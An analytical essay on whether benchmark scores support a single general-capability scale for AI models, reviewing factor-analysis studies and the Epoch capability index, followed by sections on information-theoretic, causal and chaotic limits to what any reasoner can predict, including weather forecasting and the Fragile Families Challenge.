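The numbers on the index depend on a convention. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 now because Epoch AI changed the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the present scale, but the 20-point difference does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable. A score of 150 is also unrelated to an IQ of 150.

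A convention of this kind is harmless if the steps are equal, as they are in Celsius. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the steps on the index are equal only by assumption. Suppose three models score 27, 50 and 88 per cent on the same benchmark. A logistic curve places them at −1, 0 and 2, so the second gap is twice the first. On an S-shaped curve that levels off more abruptly at the top (the complementary log-log curve), the second gap is about 1.4 times the first, and on that curve's mirror image it is about 2.7 times. The order of the models is the same on all three curves.

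According to the essay, this is a fairly minor problem, since the index would have much the same overall shape with any sensible curve. The essay's main concern is that people design benchmarks to suit current models. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, models could keep moving from 20 to 80 per cent on one benchmark after another, and progress might look steady. The index can reveal such a slowdown only on the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

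METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates another popular measure, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The index has risen roughly in a straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress put together, because the horizon more than doubled. According to the essay, the two graphs are essentially one picture with the vertical axis stretched in different ways, and neither axis measures capability itself.

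Claims that rely only on the order of scores are safer. Ho and colleagues estimate that developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model of the same capability. In principle, this estimate requires only a way to tell when two models are equally capable. They also suggest using the index to detect whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in simulations they could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. That use requires equal steps on the index to represent equal gains in capability, because otherwise a change in the rate could come from the curve instead of the models.

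### The evidence for a single factor

The index would give each model a number even if the benchmarks were unrelated, so the evidence for a common factor has to come from the scores themselves. Epoch AI compared the rankings of the same models on different benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category (such as two mathematics tests) and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One passage of Epoch AI's write-up swaps the last two figures, but the rest is consistent with the order given here.

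Some of these correlations rest on very few models. Epoch AI required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Chance is less likely to explain such high correlations across 15 or 17 benchmarks (the write-up gives both numbers).

Factor analysis, which psychologists use to summarise such correlations in human test scores, usually finds one large factor in the results of AI systems. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They thought this factor should count as achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests drew mainly on acquired knowledge.

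A later paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), found a higher figure for more recent models. Across the scores of 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. The first component of a set of human mental tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent. However, the human figure comes from people of similar age, while the AI figure comes from a mixture of small and large, old and new models.

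### Krakauer's rise and fall of the factor

A general factor could also change as the technology does. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks had enough data to compare different periods: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (writing short programs). Krakauer calculated the first principal component separately for each period.

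| Release date | Number of models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that all scores rose together in the second period because the main developers were all improving their models the same way, by making them larger. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, came next. They work through a problem at length before they answer, and he thinks they separated the ability to search deeply for a solution from the ability to recall many facts.

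This may be what happened, but the last figure is very weak evidence for it. Four models can differ in only three independent directions, so the first component has to be large. If the models had random, unrelated scores on the four benchmarks, the first component would typically account for about 60 per cent of the variance, close to the 64 per cent that Krakauer found. Models from a single period are also more alike than models from several years, which lowers correlations even if nothing else has changed. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and kept the earlier ones, the first component never fell below 90 per cent of the variance, peaking at 95.5 per cent in early 2024 and ending at 93.3 per cent.

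Krakauer had only 42 per cent of the 546 scores that a full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks would contain. Only 22 models had scores on all four of the benchmarks above, and 19 of those also had a score on a fifth, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. He calls his conclusions provisional because so many scores are missing.

The paper also miscounts its correlations in places. The abstract correctly reports 28 positive correlations for eight benchmarks, which form 28 pairs. But the text also gives 28 for six benchmarks, which form only 15 pairs, and 15 for five benchmarks, which form only 10. These errors do not affect the size of the components. Even a correct count of positive correlations can mislead, since one of the 15, between HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04.

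Krakauer looked for specialised abilities by subtracting the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks. The remainders correlated at −0.24 on average, which he takes as a sign that the general factor had masked such abilities. But the subtraction alone produces most of this average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders must therefore add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero correlate at −0.25 on average.

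After accounting for each model's overall level, scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and scores on GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80, so among models with the same overall level, those that were better at hard science questions tended to be worse at school mathematics. Because the sample had only 19 models, this pattern is a reason to look for a second factor in larger samples.

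### The evidence for more than one factor

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Most later analyses, which use larger samples, show one large factor and some smaller ones.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component of the data behind the index accounts for about half the variance, and that all the benchmarks have positive weights on it. A second component is borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if they are good at multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The post calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

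Many of the scores in this analysis were estimates. When a model had no score on a benchmark, Epoch AI used a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This probably makes the main pattern look tidier than it is, because a model with an unusual strength gets an ordinary score on every test it hasn't taken.

The largest analyses avoid this problem by using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a website that ran thousands of openly available models on the same six benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) covers 4,395 of these models and 19 kinds of task from one benchmark, including spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change places. The rank correlation between tasks averaged 0.64. It was highest (0.93) between two tasks that involve looking things up in a list, and lowest (0.11) between judging statements about sport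 and working out who is lying.

A standard factor analysis of these scores gave one dominant factor, with 72 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns suspected that this factor, like those of Burnell and of Ilić and Gignac, mostly reflected the size of the models. He built an alternative analysis that treats size as a separate influence and relates ability to score by an S-curve instead of the usual straight line. It gave two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent, in place of the dominant one. A third factor, with 14 per cent, covered much the same tasks as a smaller factor from the standard analysis.

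However, the S-curve had nearly the same effect without any information about size, giving factors with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The number of large factors therefore depends on the assumed curve, which also sets the steps of the Epoch index, and the results don't show that the dominant factor was really size. Factor analysis can often describe the same correlations either as one general ability with a few smaller ones or as several correlated abilities. Psychologists have argued since the 1930s about which description to use for people.

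*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures, specified in advance, on more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. It measured how far the correlations each structure implied were from the real ones, and how well each structure predicted held-back answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | Error in the correlations | Prediction of held-back answers |
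|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six correlated narrower ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A single general ability predicts the answers well, but adding a separate ability for each benchmark predicts them better. Six unrelated abilities predict them equally well but fit the correlations worst, because they don't reflect that models tend to do well or badly on everything. The last structure fits the correlations best but predicts the answers poorly, which suggests that it overfits the data. None of the six structures explains all the links between individual questions.

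The general factor is therefore large, and a single score loses some information. But the studies by Kearns, by Hardy and colleagues, and by Ilić and Gignac all used versions of the same leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate samples would be. Many of the leaderboard's entries are also slightly altered copies or combinations of a few original models, so four thousand entries provide much less information than four thousand separately designed systems would.

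### How a common factor can arise without a common ability

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release dates could do the same for AI models. In Krakauer's five benchmarks, release date accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in scores. If date were the only link between two benchmarks with these shares, they would correlate at

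√(0.47 × 0.72) ≈ 0.58

Correlations of about 0.6 between every pair of the five benchmarks would be enough for the first principal component to account for 68 per cent of the variance.

The real figure was 90 per cent, so release date alone does not explain it. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component still accounted for 77 per cent, and all ten correlations remained positive. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. Kearns therefore predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Something besides size still links the tasks, possibly the amount and quality of the training data, which he did not control for.

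Shared training data could also produce a common factor. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain mathematics, law, jokes and computer code. A developer who collects more and better text improves a model in all these subjects at once, even if learning law doesn't improve its mathematics. Thomson's sampling theory explains human test scores in a similar way.

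The choice of benchmarks also matters. Most have answers that a computer can mark, and developers try to do well on the popular ones. Haznitrama and colleagues take the high correlations among their 10 benchmarks as a sign that many of them measure the same thing. They also gave up to ten models a test of abstract patterns in pictures, and the results were almost unrelated to the models' average benchmark scores, with a correlation of 0.09. The sample is tiny, but the result illustrates how a factor could look general because the tests resemble one another.

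Finally, the results may fall on one line because developers work on every ability. The Claudiness post describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

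Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and tasks with many steps, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less need for such data if improvement in one field carried over to the others. But developers might spend the money even if much of the improvement did carry over.

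The best test would be an unusual task that no developer had prepared for. If models with high general scores also did well on it, the deep world would be more likely. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what developers included in the training data. The picture puzzles come closest in these studies, and they favour the contingent world. But across ten models, scores on the full set of tests that includes the puzzles, along with tests of updating a mental map and noticing that a rule has changed, correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks.

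### Alexander's argument from scale

Release date and size get in the way of finding out which abilities belong together, but they are central to predicting what larger models will do. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander argues that treating intelligence as one thing has been the most fruitful way to think about AI, and that people who think about it differently build worse systems. His title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding of a subject.

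On this view, size is the common cause of the scores rather than a confounding variable. A developer can improve a model at both grammar and chemistry without a theory of either, by making it larger and training it on more data. Hardy and colleagues found some support for this. They measured how consistent the effect of size was across different kinds of model, benchmark and contributor, with 1 meaning that it was the same everywhere. The consistency was 0.97 for the effect on the general factor and only 0.53 for the effect on raw scores. So larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor, but size was a poor guide to how much they would gain on a particular benchmark. In some cases, gains on one benchmark went with losses on another.

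A single cause can raise many abilities without making them one ability. Richer countries tend to have more hospitals, roads and orchestras, so we can predict all three fairly well from a country's income, but a government could still spend everything on roads. Similarly, more computing power may raise most abilities under current training methods, but a developer with different aims could use it to improve a narrower set of abilities.

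According to a published reply to Alexander, intelligence is a useful idea for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, which have similar designs, but not for comparing systems with different parts, such as GPT-3 and a self-driving car. At the time, GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but could not represent a client over several meetings, because it had no long-term memory. A program that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft could mine diamonds but could not build a house, because it could not see properly. The reply concludes that researchers who want to add memory, vision or movement to a model should think in terms of several factors.

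One reader of that reply answered that raw computing power might be the machine equivalent of *g*, and that recent progress had come from larger models and more data rather than from adding fields of knowledge one at a time. He expected the next generation of models, with vision built in, to need little extra work to write programs for football-playing robots.

Developers have since given language models vision and ways to store notes, so the gaps the reply described were not permanent. But its argument still has force, because developers had to add these parts, and a larger text-only model would still have been blind. Alexander's case is strongest for systems that already have the necessary inputs and training. More computing power then tends to improve most of what they can already do, at different rates. In Krakauer's data, average gains were 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on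 MATH, although some of that difference arises because MMLU scores were already closer to 100 per cent.

### People and future systems on the same line

The Epoch index ranks AI models, and people don't necessarily fit on it. If its formula held exactly for people too, anyone with a higher capability than a model would score higher on every benchmark, because the predicted score always rises with *C*. Haznitrama and colleagues report results that contradict this. In a text version of a puzzle about finding the missing piece of a pattern, nine people averaged 43 per cent and GPT-5 scored 54. In a game about finding tokens hidden in boxes, shown only as pictures, eleven people averaged between 0.88 and 0.96 out of 1 and GPT-5 scored 0.63, although it had a record of its earlier moves and the people did not. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when a text description was added to the pictures.

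GPT-5 cannot be both above and below these people on a single scale of capability. The difficulty scale also fails, because it requires the same tasks to be hard for everyone. Haznitrama and colleagues compared the order of difficulty of different versions of the tests and found a typical correlation of about 0.79 between two people. The correlation with people was about as high for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but near zero or negative for the other eight models. This may be a sign that stronger models have difficulty with the same tasks as people, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

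Researchers had trouble placing people on the index in 2026 because most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on difficult science questions, while many models do the opposite. One version of the index kept a single line by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Another, completed in August, used four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. It was far better than the single line at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

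On the four-axis chart, the best models were above every group of people in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They were about level with skilled non-specialists on long practical tasks, and probably above the average person but below experts on abstract puzzles. These positions are uncertain because the researchers had only about 6 per cent of the possible scores, and had to assume that experts are at least as good as non-experts on every axis and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs of the analysis placed people differently. The chart still gives only a partial order of people and machines, because it puts the same model above experts on one axis and below them on another.

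The index is a better guide to future AI models, as long as developers keep building them in the same way. Nearly all the models in it are general-purpose language models whose makers want them to do well on many tasks. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, would have scored zero on almost every benchmark. The general factor partly reflects what companies have chosen to sell, and it would be much weaker if half the systems in the data were specialists like AlphaGo.

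Someone who extends the line can reasonably expect the next general-purpose models to do better on most existing benchmarks and on similar new ones. They have much less reason to expect progress on tasks unlike any benchmark. They could also miss a narrow but important change. If a system became far better than people at AI research and stayed the same at everything else, its score might rise very little if the mix included few research-like benchmarks.

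## What no system can know because its observations do not contain it

Benchmark scores are little help in judging the claim that enough intelligence would make a system omniscient, because benchmarks consist mostly of questions that somebody can already answer. A mathematical limit is more useful. No reasoner, whether a mouse or a superintelligence, can get more information out of its data than the data contain.

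### The most that any guesser can achieve

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of 16 boxes, and a sensor shows only whether it is in the first eight or the last eight. A guesser's plan for which box to name after each reading includes at most two boxes, so it can be right in at most 2 of the 16 cases. Picking boxes at random doesn't help, because a random plan does no better on average than the best fixed one.

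Changing the question that the sensor answers doesn't help either. If it showed only whether the prize was in box 1, the guesser would be certain in one case out of 16 and would otherwise have one chance in 15. The chance of success is then

1/16 + (15/16 × 1/15) = 2/16

In general, with *n* equally likely possibilities and an observation that can take *m* values, nobody can expect to be right more than *m* times in *n*. Four yes-or-no readings have 16 combinations, so a guesser who chooses the four questions well can find the prize every time. Intelligence can improve a guesser's results up to this limit but not beyond it. For example, a guesser who ignores the single sensor is right only once in 16.

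Information theory extends this to noisy data and unequal chances. It measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A prize in one of 16 boxes leaves 4 bits of uncertainty, of which the sensor removes 1. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If X is the state of the world, Y is a system's data and Z is anything the system computes from Y, then

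I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

By the data-processing inequality, processing an observation cannot add information about what produced it. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a car's number plate into crisp digits, but if two different plates would have produced exactly the same blur, no software can tell from the photograph which plate it shows.

Y has to include everything the system has already learned and everything its designers built in. For example, a program with a list of registered cars might find that only one of the two plates exists. The inequality also concerns facts about the world, and doesn't stop anyone from working out new mathematics without new data.

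*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not answer, describes some questions as data-limited. A question may be data-limited because nobody measured the relevant facts, because something destroyed the record, or because many different histories would have left the same traces. A more intelligent system could infer more from the traces that remain, but it could not recover information they no longer contain.

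People can easily misjudge where such a limit lies. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to read it from the dark lines in a spectrum, so starlight had contained the information all along. The inequality proves that a limit exists, but we have to study the data to find out how far human reasoning falls short of it.

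### Sources of information that cannot be ranked

Two systems with different data may not be comparable even if both reason perfectly. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of information without assuming what they will be used for. One source ranks at least as high as another if it lets an ideal decision-maker do at least as well in every possible decision. Blackwell proved that this happens exactly when adding noise to the first source can imitate the second. A sharp photograph ranks above a blurred copy because anyone who has the sharp one can blur it.

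Most pairs of sources are not related in this way. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example that we can read as two medical tests. Test A never raises a false alarm but misses 10 per cent of ill patients. Test B never misses an ill patient but raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy ones. Suppose half the patients are ill, and that a correct decision is worth 2 points for an ill patient and 1 for a healthy one. The average scores are then:

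- Test A: ½ × 0.9 × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.4
- Test B: ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.9 × 1 = 1.45

If a correct decision about a healthy patient is worth 2 points and one about an ill patient is worth 1, the two tests swap scores. Which test scores higher therefore depends on how the points are assigned, even though both tests give 0.76 bits of information about a patient.

A source can supply more information than another and still be less useful. In another example from Rauh and colleagues, recast here as a game, a player opens one of two boxes, and there may be no prize in either. The player can consult one of two sources, each of which gives one of two equally likely readings.

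| Source and reading | No prize | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Chance of winning with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A, reading 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Source A, reading 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Source B, reading 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Source B, reading 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Source B gives the player about 0.66 bits of information on the state of the game, and source A gives only 0.31. Yet the player wins half the time with A and three-eighths of the time with B. Much of the information from B is about whether there is a prize, which the player can't change.

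Differences in what systems can observe make it harder to rank them on a single scale, regardless of how their minds work. An observer with a microscope and one with a telescope may be impossible to rank, even if they reason equally well, because each sees things the other cannot. Counting the bits each receives would not settle which should rank higher.

A machine could avoid this difficulty by collecting more sources. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that observing two things together is more informative than observing one of them alone. A system with both the microscope and the telescope would therefore rank at least as high as either observer. An ideal reasoner with every human source of information and some others would do at least as well as any human in every decision, but part of that advantage would come from its instruments.

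### Causes that passive data leave open

Some questions can't be answered even with unlimited observations, because the data are the wrong kind. For example, suppose a sealed machine has a red light and a green light. Each is on half the time, and in 80 per cent of minutes they are both on or both off. This pattern could arise because the red light controls the green one, the green controls the red, or a hidden switch controls both.

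| What is inside the machine | Green is on when red comes on by itself | Green is on when someone forces red on |
|---|---|---|
| Red controls green | 80% | 80% |
| Green controls red | 80% | 50% |
| A hidden switch controls both | 80% | 50% |

Someone who only watches will see the same pattern in all three cases, even after a billion more minutes. Forcing the red light on distinguishes the first case from the other two. To tell those two apart, the observer must also force the green light on.

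*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that passive data never determines the results of all possible interventions without added assumptions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information can be missing. In one family of causal models, even with infinite passive data, the number of missing bits grows with the square of the number of variables, so doubling the variables roughly quadruples it.

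In hospital records, for example, a missing blood test may mean that the patient looked well or that the ward was short of staff. The records reflect both the patient's condition and the hospital's practices. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) argues that even data from many hospitals may not be enough to determine how the patient's true physical state affects the outcome. If so, a better algorithm could not determine it from the same records either.

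Assumptions can help a great deal. If the red light always came on a second before the green, most people would stop suspecting that the green light controlled it, though a hidden switch with a delay could produce the same sequence. Language models also have more than passive data, because their training text describes many experiments. A model can learn from a journal article that forcing the red light on did not affect the green one. But if nobody has done the experiment and no safe assumption can replace it, someone will have to do it.

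### How much information can improve control

Intelligence is also the ability to change things, so limits on knowledge might matter less to a system that can act. A timer that turns on the heating at six every morning acts without measuring anything, which engineers call open-loop control. A thermostat measures the temperature first, which is closed-loop control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound on how much the measurement can add:

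ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I(X; C)

The two ΔH terms are the bits of uncertainty about the system that the best controller can remove with and without measuring it. I(X; C) is the information that the controller gets about the system's state. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup, with equal chances of heads and tails, and the controller can turn it over or leave it. If the controller doesn't look, nothing it does will change the 50 per cent chance of heads. Looking at the coin provides 1 bit of information, which is enough to make heads certain. A blurred look that is right only 90 per cent of the time provides 0.53 bits. The controller can then get heads 90 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A cleverer controller could do no better, because this one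 has already used all the information it had.

But some actions need no information. If the controller may swap the coin for one that shows heads, it doesn't need to look at the original. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so whoever supplies the bowl controls the marble without knowing where it started. Touchette and Lloyd's bound includes such actions in the open-loop term, which has no fixed limit. A system with powerful tools may therefore need to know very little about the things it controls.

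The bound applies only to a single action, though *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes similar results for repeated ones. It also concerns only how many bits of uncertainty a controller removes, not whether anyone wants the outcome. A controller that always turned the coin to tails would remove as much uncertainty as one that always turned it to heads.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

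In a chaotic system, small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *T* days, its size after *t* days is *e* × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which happens after

*t* = *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*)

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the prediction horizon by 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about 20 days. Extending it another 20 days would require measurements a thousand times more precise again.

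If a small error in a billiard ball's direction grows tenfold at each collision, a player who knew the starting angle to one part in 10<sup>100</sup> would still lose track of the ball after about 100 collisions. Outside influences make prediction fail much sooner. *The Structure of Opacity* reports the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe makes the paths of gas molecules unpredictable after about 50 collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides that many times in about ten billionths of a second.

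Chaos limits some predictions about a system but has little effect on others. Engineers can still predict the pressure of the gas, because pressure is an average over a vast number of molecules and hardly depends on the path of any one. Similarly, nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris at noon on a particular day next January, but it will probably be colder than at noon on a day in July.

If forecast errors take a fixed time to double, better measurements always extend how far ahead we can predict, however slowly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might be harder to predict than this, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a single cloud can spoil the forecast for that cloud within an hour, then for the storm around it, and later for the whole weather system.

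To see why this could make the horizon finite, suppose that errors in features 500 km across take five days to spoil the forecast for features 1,000 km across, and that halving both sizes halves the time.

| Largest features with errors at the start | Days until the forecast fails at 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 5 |
| 250 km | 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 |
| 125 km | 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 8.75 |
| about 1 km | 9.99 |

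The total horizon never reaches ten days. Improving the resolution of the observations from 500 km to 1 km nearly doubles it, but observing everything below 1 km, down to individual molecules, adds only about 14 minutes. These numbers are invented, and real features may not follow such a neat rule, but the horizon is finite whenever the time added at each finer scale shrinks fast enough.

In two physics-based models examined in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), the tiniest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further extended the forecast by less and less. The paper calls this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. Nobody can check it directly in the real atmosphere, since we can't run the same week twice with one cloud changed.

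### Whether two weeks is the limit for weather

Meteorologists often put the limit of day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues rather than to Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Lorenz's 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged.

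More recent estimates are somewhat longer. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Falko Judt's pairs of almost identical simulations took about 17 days to diverge completely at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averages of many forecasts, which smooth out the unpredictable details, keep some skill for about 23 days.

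Vonich and Hakim questioned the limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions step by step until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as small as the usual errors in weather data. They reduced the average error ten days ahead by 86 per cent, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 of the cases, fitted over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

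Vonich and Hakim conclude that some starting conditions allow forecasts of the atmosphere about a month ahead. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz's argument implies. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments to the starting conditions used information about later weather.

The forecasts fitted over 14 days also stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30, even though the fitting did not use the last two weeks. This does not necessarily show a longer horizon, because a forecast that still matches the real weather on day 14 is much like a new forecast started that day with good data, which we would expect to last about two more weeks.

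The adjustments may also have corrected faults in GraphCast instead of errors in the weather data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its error fell most on day 4, by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast that day. Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjustments, which may explain part of the difference.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the starting conditions alone and altered GraphCast instead, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. Many mixtures of the two corrections worked about equally well. As with the sealed machine and its lights, the match between forecast and weather could not show which explanation was right. A second model, Pangu-Weather, helped to separate them. When Vonich and Hakim accepted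 a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, the gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 to 10 per cent.

Nearly all AI weather models lack the rapid growth of small errors that physics-based models have. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this to the training data, which leave out small and fast features. They trained networks on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data, but they did not reproduce the butterfly effect. The slow growth of errors in GraphCast may therefore come from its training data, so it is weak evidence about the atmosphere.

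The networks with less data did better. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because an ideal reasoner could have ignored the fast variables when they didn't help. A real network that learns to copy every small step also learns how errors in the fast variables spread to the slow ones. Forecasts from the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward in 24-hour steps stayed skillful for 9.3 days, compared with 2 days for the version that uses one-hour steps.

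For now, the limit for predicting large-scale weather on a particular day appears to be between two weeks and a month ahead, and researchers disagree about whether perfect instruments could extend it much further. Either way, such forecasts fall far short of those of the intelligence Laplace imagined, which would know the whole future as clearly as the past.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Nobody has equations for human lives as good as those for the atmosphere, so the evidence about how far lives can be predicted comes from attempts to predict them. The most thorough attempt began with a study of more than 4,200 American families with children born around 2000. Researchers interviewed the families six times over 15 years about their health, income, schooling and relationships.

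In 2017 Matthew Salganik and colleagues turned this study into a competition. Hundreds of researchers received the data from birth to age nine, nearly 13,000 variables for each family, and some of the results from age 15. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15 for the remaining families:

- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- whether the household had suffered material hardship
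- whether it had faced eviction
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether the carer had taken part in job training.

The organisers kept the answers for a final set of families hidden until the end. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, did poorly.

The organisers measured accuracy by R², which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, which means their typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than that from always predicting the average. For the other four outcomes they reached about 0.05, which means it was about 2.5 per cent smaller. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries.

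The poor results have several possible causes, and only some of them are observation limits. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which introduces a later competition to predict who will have a child, lists the main ones. Researchers may misunderstand how children develop, the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning to find the patterns. A superintelligence could help researchers understand child development and might need fewer examples to find the patterns, but it could do nothing about inherent unpredictability.

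For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), some of the researchers went back to 40 of the families and conducted 114 interviews with 73 people. The paper divides prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises when the data contain a pattern that the algorithm missed. Irreducible error remains even for the best possible algorithm with that data, because families who look the same in the data can have different outcomes. If two children have identical records at age nine, and one later averages 3.5 in school and the other 2.5, the best prediction for both is 3.0, which is off by half a point for each.

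Irreducible error can come from events after the last interview (such as a death in the family or a new friend), facts that no question covered, and answers too rough to show what mattered. A 2025 review, *Predictability of Complex Systems*, also stresses the long gap between data collection and the outcomes, during which many unobserved shocks can occur.

"Irreducible" here means irreducible with these data. Monthly interviews would have recorded some of those events. So would a system with access to everyone's messages and bank accounts, and it might predict far better without being more intelligent. The Challenge therefore shows that the methods available in 2017, applied to a large survey, left most of the variation in these outcomes unexplained, but not how predictable lives are in principle.

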